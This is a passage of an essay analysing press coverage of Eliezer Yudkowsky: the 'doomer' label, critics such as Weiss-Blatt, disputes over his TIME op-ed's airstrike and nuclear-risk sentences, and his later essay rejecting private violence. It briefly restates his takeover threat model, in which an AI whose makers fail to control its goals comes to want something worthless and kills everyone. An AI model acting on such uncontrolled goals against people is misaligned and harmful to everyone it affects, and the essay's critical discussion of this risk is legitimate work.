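The blogger's summary gives Crowley some support. It used the term "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill everyone, but then reported that people commonly answer the question with the moment AI reaches human level, which is not a probability. The blogger also objected that the real danger lies in what people will do with AI, since a system will do whatever its designers want. Yudkowsky argues that designers do not know how to make a system do what they want, and the blogger missed this argument rather than rejecting it. This is only one reader of one article, and the misunderstanding may not be Marantz's fault.

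### The word "doomer"

Bloomberg had called Yudkowsky an "AI Doomer" before the op-ed, and within weeks of its publication, the Post used "doomer" as the name of a camp. Prospect later paired the term with "accelerationist" in the phrase "doomer or accelerationist scenarios."

Landau-Taylor (2025) writes in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that most of the people now called "doomers" first spoke of "AI safety", until groups with smaller worries, such as biased algorithms, took over the name. They moved to "AI alignment" and lost that name too. Yudkowsky then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism", which was too specific to be applied to lesser problems, but hardly anyone used it. "Doomer" came from their opponents. Landau-Taylor is one of those opponents, but this account is rather generous to the doomers. The Post recalled that "AI safety" used to mean practical matters like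 stopping self-driving cars from crashing, so the people worried about extinction had also taken the name from others.

The LessWrong post *Some reasons to not say Doomer* argued that the label turns a belief, which someone holds because of evidence and could give up, into an identity that people defend as they would defend a tribe. The word also sounds like "boomer", as in the put-down "OK boomer". The fear of mockery was reasonable, since the print title of Marantz's feature was "Ok, Doomer". Outsiders mostly apply the label to people who never chose it. It is also vague. The author had thought it meant someone who puts the chance of doom above about 80%, but people at a party gave other definitions. The post suggested saying "AI pessimist" or simply stating what the person believes.

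Landau-Taylor regrets that "doomer" is rude but uses it anyway, because the movement's members don't agree on a name, no other name is widely understood, and a writer has to call these people something. This argument works for a movement but less well for an article about one man, because a reporter can state what Yudkowsky expects in about as many words as it takes to explain the term.

### Too much attention, or the wrong kind

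Several critics thought the press had been far too kind to him. In April 2023, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, complained in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* that TIME and The New York Times were now publishing tabloid-style scare stories. Weiss-Blatt accused Yudkowsky of making a living from panic, listed seven criteria for identifying doomers, and claimed he met them all.

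Yudkowsky does not fit all of Weiss-Blatt's criteria, which include believing that only he and a chosen few can stop the AI and that frightened people should therefore give him money. In the op-ed he asked governments to act and did not ask readers for donations. Other criteria, such as "making up fake scenarios", assume that the scenarios are fake. Weiss-Blatt says only Yudkowsky and the campaigner Tristan Harris pass the full test, but also counts Altman as a doomer, though he heads OpenAI and Yudkowsky wants its training runs stopped.

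Weiss-Blatt had better evidence about the incentives of the press. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a since-deleted tweet by Steve Rose of The Guardian, who reported that an article on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best cases. The headline of the worst-case article quoted Yudkowsky on everyone falling dead in the same second. Such figures give editors a reason to call Yudkowsky again, whether or not he is right.

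The Freethink article also faults reporters for quoting warnings without mentioning the movements and donors behind them. That seems fair for much daily news, but not for the guides, since Semafor and the Post both named funders and the Post gave sums. Weiss-Blatt was still objecting to Yudkowsky's prominence three years after the op-ed, and in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) criticised a documentary for setting the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic".

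Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compared him to Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that overpopulation would bring mass famine. The population more than doubled without the famines he predicted, but in the meantime India forcibly sterilised people and China limited families to one child. The comparison is worth taking seriously because a false alarm can do great harm if governments act on it, and a ban on AI might lead to deaths that new drugs would have prevented.

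The comparison with Ehrlich is weaker as a forecast about Yudkowsky. Ehrlich set dates for his predictions, and those dates passed. Pessimists Archive took a date for Yudkowsky from his tweet about children conceived in 2022, reporting that they have "only" a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. The word "only" was not in Yudkowsky's tweet, and his point was that AGI might take surprisingly long.

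Pessimists Archive asks by what year Yudkowsky will admit he was wrong if the world has not ended. He has no such year, because he predicts what will happen if somebody builds a superintelligence, whenever that is. This makes his prediction hard to refute by waiting. But he had told Horgan what would make the worry unnecessary, including control methods that carry over from weak AIs to strong ones, and researchers can look for those now.

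The article also attacks his comparison with chess, arguing that a program can practise a bounded game against itself millions of times, but nobody can practise taking over the world. This is one of the few replies in the coverage to an argument he made. One commenter answered that this difference explains why chess programs came first, but not why other abilities should never follow.

Researchers in AI ethics had a different complaint. De Vynck covered it for the Post in May 2023. *The debate over whether AI will destroy us is dividing Silicon Valley* does not mention Yudkowsky. Four researchers, including Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had responded to the pause letter by warning people not to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wanted attention on companies that were exploiting workers and concentrating power. Their 2020 paper had described language models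 as "stochastic parrots", systems that predict the next word without understanding the text. Sara Hooker, who ran a research lab at the start-up Cohere, told De Vynck that far more working researchers focus on current risks than on extinction.

None of these articles showed that worry about extinction had reduced the attention paid to bias or working conditions, though this is plausible for a newspaper with limited space. Semafor's guide gave each worry its own short paragraph. The complaint that extinction is a distraction cannot settle the argument with Yudkowsky, because whether it is a distraction depends on whether it is coming. Some ethicists added that talk of extinction helps companies advertise their products as immensely powerful. Yudkowsky almost certainly did not intend that, but the history of DeepMind and OpenAI suggests that his warnings did attract people who wanted to build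 AI.

Crowley asked for more about the ideas and Weiss-Blatt for more about the people and their money, which seem to be opposite requests. On LessWrong, a commenter under *Advice for journalists* defended reporters against complaints like Crowley's, arguing that such critics ignore why journalists write about people and the constraints they work under. Readers do follow a person more easily than an argument, but Crowley's complaint is the better one, at least where Yudkowsky is concerned. The Post's guide already answers most of what Weiss-Blatt wanted reporters to ask, but it has only one sentence on why everyone would die.

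### After the doomers' moment

In August 2024 The Atlantic judged that the doomers' moment had passed. A year later, the magazine called them more panicked and "harder to dismiss" in the summary line of *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025).

The older way of writing about Yudkowsky continued after the change. When he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the New Statesman ran *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025). Watkins declares that Yudkowsky is not "a serious person" and lists his admirers and associates, among them Thiel, Altman and Grimes, along with Roko's Basilisk and the fan fiction. Watkins also says Yudkowsky rejects the possibility that AI could ever be aligned, though Yudkowsky had told the TED audience that the problem was solvable in principle. The book, Watkins writes, has "no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres this time".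 The op-ed had not mentioned such strikes either. Like VICE, Watkins conflates its airstrikes with its remark about nuclear risk.

Watkins ends by conceding that AI may or may not kill everyone, and argues that Yudkowsky was really writing about his fear of death. Yudkowsky's reply to Horgan about escapism applies here too, because he could be afraid of dying and still be right about AI.

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a post warning about the race to superintelligence, which passed 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune, compared this response with the response to earlier warnings, such as the 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg attributed much of the difference to public anger about data centers and cautioned that an idea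 can spread because people keep seeing it, whether or not it is true. The headline still uses the word "doomer", but Lichtenberg's history begins with Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google in May 2023 and does not mention Yudkowsky.

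## How Yudkowsky answered the coverage

Yudkowsky began answering his critics the day after the op-ed appeared, posting long statements on Twitter on 30 and 31 March 2023. LessWrong's copy of TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* includes both as addenda. In the first he replied to people who had described the op-ed as a call for violence, and in the second to people who thought he had proposed nuclear strikes. He named no newspaper or magazine in either, though VICE published its article about nuclear war on 31 March.

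### Law and violence

His first reply starts from the claim that laws and treaties in general rest on force. People who break a law go to jail, and if they try to escape, someone will shoot them. A treaty that works may require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He credited George Orwell and the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein with teaching him that a writer should admit this. Orwell objected to regimes that hid mass graves behind vague phrases. Heinlein thought that anyone who eats meat should be willing to visit a farm and try killing a chicken.

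Yudkowsky had mentioned airstrikes on purpose. He wanted opponents to be able to argue that the treaty was not worth the use of force, and he thought critics who quoted the passage as a call for "violence" were punishing him for being frank about the force involved.

He then distinguished lawful force from unlawful force. People who oppose violence, he argued, do not usually object to punching a mugger or collecting taxes. His example was a city councillor who enforces rules against new housing. Yudkowsky thinks those rules are wrong and that force ultimately backs them, but he does not endorse shooting the councillor. In his view, a gunman who justified himself by saying the council was "being violent" would be misusing the word. Yudkowsky did not claim that lawful force is always right, and he allowed that one can make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery.

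Yudkowsky complained about how people would understand the phrase "a call for violence". Most would think he wanted his readers to attack somebody, and he did not. One LessWrong reader objected that a person killed by the police is just as dead as any other victim, which is true but doesn't address his complaint.

His argument is weaker when he moves from laws to treaties. Unlike a country's law, which binds everyone who lives there, a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and he wanted governments to be willing to strike a country that had not joined. The United Nations Charter allows states to use force in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, which Russia and China can each veto. An airstrike on a Russian data center would not be lawful just because a state carried it out.

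### The nuclear sentence

On 31 March he explained what he had meant by running "some risk of nuclear exchange". If a country outside the agreement builds a data center that might kill everyone, the allies should be willing to destroy it with conventional weapons, even if that country threatens nuclear retaliation. He added that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first "continues to make sense to me". The op-ed's wording supports him, since "willing to run some risk" would be a strange way to propose a nuclear attack.

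He wanted the allies to announce all this as a deterrent. Suppose Britain, the United States and China believe a large Russian GPU cluster could kill everyone, and would bomb it even if they knew Russia would answer with nuclear weapons. If Russia's leaders think the allies are bluffing, they build the cluster, the allies bomb it, and the result is a nuclear war neither side wanted. Knowing the allies are serious would give Russia's leaders a strong reason not to build it. Yudkowsky pointed out that the allies should be equally explicit even if they were wrong about the danger, because their belief would cause the war either way.

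This works only if Russia can still back down. If its leaders have publicly committed themselves as well, clear threats give neither side a way out.

The proposal also depends on how dangerous the cluster is. Let *p* be the chance that it kills everyone, *q* the chance that bombing it starts a nuclear war, and *E* and *N* the badness of extinction and of nuclear war. Bombing it is worth the risk if *pE* is greater than *qN*. Yudkowsky thinks *p* is close to one for a powerful enough system, so for him the strike is worth it whatever *q* is. Someone who puts *p* at 1% and *q* at 50% would support the strike only if they thought extinction was more than fifty times as bad as nuclear war. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made much the same point, writing that the plan might make sense given Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom but was otherwise a very bad idea.

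Yudkowsky did not dispute that agreements such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bind only their signatories, and he conceded that an alliance that declares it will strike a non-signatory is doing something "extraordinary". He still wanted such an alliance because he thought a ban that needed every country's consent was impossible. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. The precedent fits badly because Iraq had joined the treaty and Israel had not, so a non-signatory bombed a signatory, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to fire back.

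Yudkowsky was less convincing about why people misread him. He claimed that any fresh reader would find his meaning obvious, and that people saw nuclear strikes in the op-ed because somebody had told them to. A LessWrong user who reposted his statement doubted this, and thought some of the site's members had probably read the op-ed quickly and concluded on their own that he meant nuclear strikes. One commenter who had accused him of calling for nuclear strikes looked at the article again, withdrew the charge and said he had misremembered it. After rereading the op-ed, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum decided that Yudkowsky more likely meant conventional bombs, but still considered this nuclear brinkmanship because bombing Russia or China is an act of war.

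Others tried to correct the record for him. On 2 April, a Twitter user proposed a note under the site's scheme for flagging misleading tweets, pointing out that the op-ed "does not call for nuclear strikes" (Birdwatch Archive, 2023). The note received four ratings, and its status remained "needs more ratings". The user also described the op-ed as an attack on Yann LeCun's and Facebook's AI research, though Yudkowsky had mentioned neither LeCun nor Facebook.

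### Who would bomb whom

The Washington Post's guide to the AI factions, which ITPro Today reprinted on 12 April, and the entry on Yudkowsky in TIME's list of influential people both changed the airstrike passage when summarising it, though neither turned it into a nuclear attack.

| Text | Who strikes | The target | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The op-ed: "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" | Not stated; by implication, countries in the agreement | A data center in a country outside the agreement | Intelligence shows that the country is building a GPU cluster |
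| The Post: "calling for American airstrikes on foreign data centers if necessary" | The United States | Any foreign data center | "If necessary" |
| TIME's entry: governments may "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" | Governments | A "rogue" data center | After "violations" of a multinational agreement |

The Post's "American" was a reasonable guess, because Yudkowsky had written that the policy might start with the United States. But the Post left out the agreement, so it described one country bombing others instead of a coalition enforcing a ban. It also said he was "calling for" strikes, when he had asked governments to be willing to carry them out. The words "if necessary" convey part of that difference, but Yudkowsky could fairly complain that the Post made him sound more eager for war than he was.

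TIME's entry made Yudkowsky sound less radical, because "violations" leaves out countries that never joined the agreement. TIME could have accurately said in one sentence that he wanted countries in the agreement to be willing to bomb a data center in a country outside it, which he had conceded was extraordinary.

### "Bombing datacenters"

In 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a long essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He complained that people quote him as calling for bombing datacenters, which he said he had never done. He wrote that TIME had given him one day to write the op-ed so that it would be topical, but that he thought he was wording the passage about datacenters carefully. He argued that even out of context, his sentence was plainly about a state's use of force, not "some guy with a truck bomb".

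Yudkowsky is right that the quotation is false. As a paraphrase it is only incomplete, because destroying a building by airstrike is bombing it. He blamed some accelerationists for the fabrication, not the press. When people told him the difference was unimportant, he replied, "If it is worth it to you to lie about, it must be important." That assumes the misquotation was a lie, though some people may only have been careless. But the short version leaves out the government, which is a serious omission after an attack on someone's home.

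In the essay, he also explained lawful force more clearly than in the 2023 statements, as force that people can predict and avoid and that comes from a short list of known sources. By that standard, a country outside the agreement can escape an airstrike by heeding a clear warning. He imagined the allies telling North Korea, which he said had about 50 nuclear bombs, to shut down an unmonitored data center or have it destroyed with conventional weapons. He doubted that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons.

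Yudkowsky's example of an unclear warning was Britain's promise to defend Poland, which he said Hitler misjudged after reading the polite diplomatic messages himself. A commenter corrected him, saying that Hitler had consulted his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who assured him that the British were bluffing. If so, plainer language might not have helped, since Hitler had an adviser telling him not to believe the warning.

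Yudkowsky also called "nuking datacenters" a fabricated quotation, and wrote that a conventional missile would be enough. Another commenter replied with a remark he had made on the Bankless podcast in February 2023, before the op-ed, which *Full Transcript* confirms. He had compared advanced AI to a laundry detergent that spits out gold until somebody piles up enough to ignite the atmosphere, and nobody can calculate how much that takes. He doubted that politicians would ever control it. He then wondered what "the winning world" would look like, and asked how the United States and China could come to sign a treaty "whereby they would both use nuclear weapons against Russia" if it built too large a GPU cluster.

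In this example Russia has attacked nobody, so the treaty would commit both countries to using nuclear weapons first. He thought this outcome was out of reach and wasn't proposing it as a policy, but he did describe it as part of winning. VICE's claim that he wanted to threaten countries with nuclear weapons fits this remark much better than it fits the op-ed.

Yudkowsky had already retracted the remark on his Twitter account within days of the op-ed. He wrote that he had not remembered saying it, had been speaking off the cuff, and did not endorse it as a goal. He said he would "recant and apologize for that phrasing and example". The commenter added a link to this retraction after another user objected that it was missing.

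The apology leaves no doubt about his policy, but it makes his statement of 31 March look overconfident. He wrote in that statement that the taboo on first use "continues" to make sense to him, only weeks after he had imagined a treaty that would break it. He also advised readers to lower their trust in anyone who told them he had suggested nuclear strikes in TIME, but some of those people may have been remembering the podcast.

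### Violence by individuals

Most of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that private violence cannot stop superintelligence. Yudkowsky writes that a ban has to hold everywhere, because an AI built in Iceland could kill people on the other side of the world. If the head of one laboratory tried to shut it down, the owners would find a replacement, and if one company collapsed, its rivals would buy its chips. Ending 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity. He compares a desperate person who turns to violence to a parent who kills puppies because a child has cancer, which would not cure the child however sure the parent was of the diagnosis.

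He also called such violence bad, and wrote that he wanted Altman to fear nothing beyond the ordinary force of law. But he spent much more of the essay on why violence is useless than on why it is wrong, which bothered some sympathetic readers. One recalled that people had asked whether terrorism would be acceptable if it worked. Yudkowsky had denied saying so and linked to his older essay on why the ends do not justify the means among humans. The reader still wanted a plainer account of why terrorism is wrong.

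The moral objection to violence matters because the practical one is incomplete. Another commenter replied that delay helps if people use the time to pass a treaty. Yudkowsky also claimed that violence makes a movement lose public sympathy. A commenter who had reviewed the research on protests was 80% confident that violent ones do not work, but only 40% confident that they backfire. Yudkowsky is probably right that attacking Altman does nothing to prevent extinction, but it would still be wrong for someone who disagreed to throw the bottle.

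### Ideas and personalities

Yudkowsky's 2023 statements and his 2026 essay address how people interpreted the op-ed, but not the portraits of him in Rolling Stone, TIME and The Guardian. His interviews show his attitude to publicity. On Bankless, he said that he felt burned out and that he had time for podcasts because he was taking "something of a sabbatical" after twenty years of work. When the episode found an audience, he did more interviews in what TIME called a "media blitz", including one on the podcast of Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas.

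MIRI was also turning toward public communication and policy. Yudkowsky had once told people who hoped to solve the problem through policy to practise on something easier, such as banning research that makes viruses more dangerous. By October 2023 he was MIRI's chair, and in January 2024 its new chief executive wrote that policy work offered "a glimmer of hope". Yudkowsky later said he was still not very optimistic about policy, but that there was "just nothing else left".

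He was warier of articles about himself. Kevin Roose of The New York Times profiled him in September 2025 under the headline *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*. According to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, which reprints the profile, he resisted being profiled at first because he thinks rational people should care about ideas, not personalities. He eventually agreed, partly because he hoped to persuade more people to help stop superintelligence.

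Yudkowsky got some of what he wanted from Roose, who explained why a more intelligent AI would not automatically be kinder and put several objections to him. When Roose raised researchers' progress in understanding the inner workings of AI models, Yudkowsky compared this to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed the theory of rocks falling off cliffs. The comparison assumes that his theory is as well established as gravity, which his critics deny. When Roose asked about present harms such as job loss, Yudkowsky replied that nobody would have wanted Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, to spend all his time on factory workers poisoned by radium paint. This is a better answer, but it too helps only if the larger danger is real.

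Roose also reported Yudkowsky's complaint that the paper-clip story, which Rolling Stone had used, rests on a misunderstanding of his idea. In Yudkowsky's version, nobody asks for paper clips. The AI ends up wanting something worthless because its makers failed to control what it wants. This version is closer to the argument of his TED talk.

Roose's profile also contains inaccuracies. He wrote that Yudkowsky thinks "we" should bomb data centers if rogue nations break international agreements, repeating TIME's mistake about countries that never signed them. Roose also wrote that "death with dignity" meant helping people accept their fate, but Yudkowsky's post had told them to keep improving the odds.

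Roose asked Yudkowsky whether he worried that followers might turn to violence or hunger strikes. Yudkowsky answered that humanity was more likely to die of doing too little than too much, and that refusing to discuss the threat because somebody might "do something stupid" would be a foolish way to go extinct. DT Next prints no condemnation of violence from him, although he had rejected unlawful force in 2023. He may have given one that Roose left out. After the attack on Altman's house, he repeated his point about speaking freely of the threat, but in an essay where he also told his own side at length not to attack anyone.

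Before his book tour, Yudkowsky trimmed his beard and replaced a golden top hat with a newsboy cap, a change he called "a result of observer feedback". He was less accommodating about forecasts, complaining to Roose about the "obsession with timelines" and telling people who trade probabilities of everyone dying to "stop making up these numbers". That is a fair criticism of headlines that reduced his views to a countdown, but Roose's article begins with Yudkowsky telling him, when they first met, that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him.
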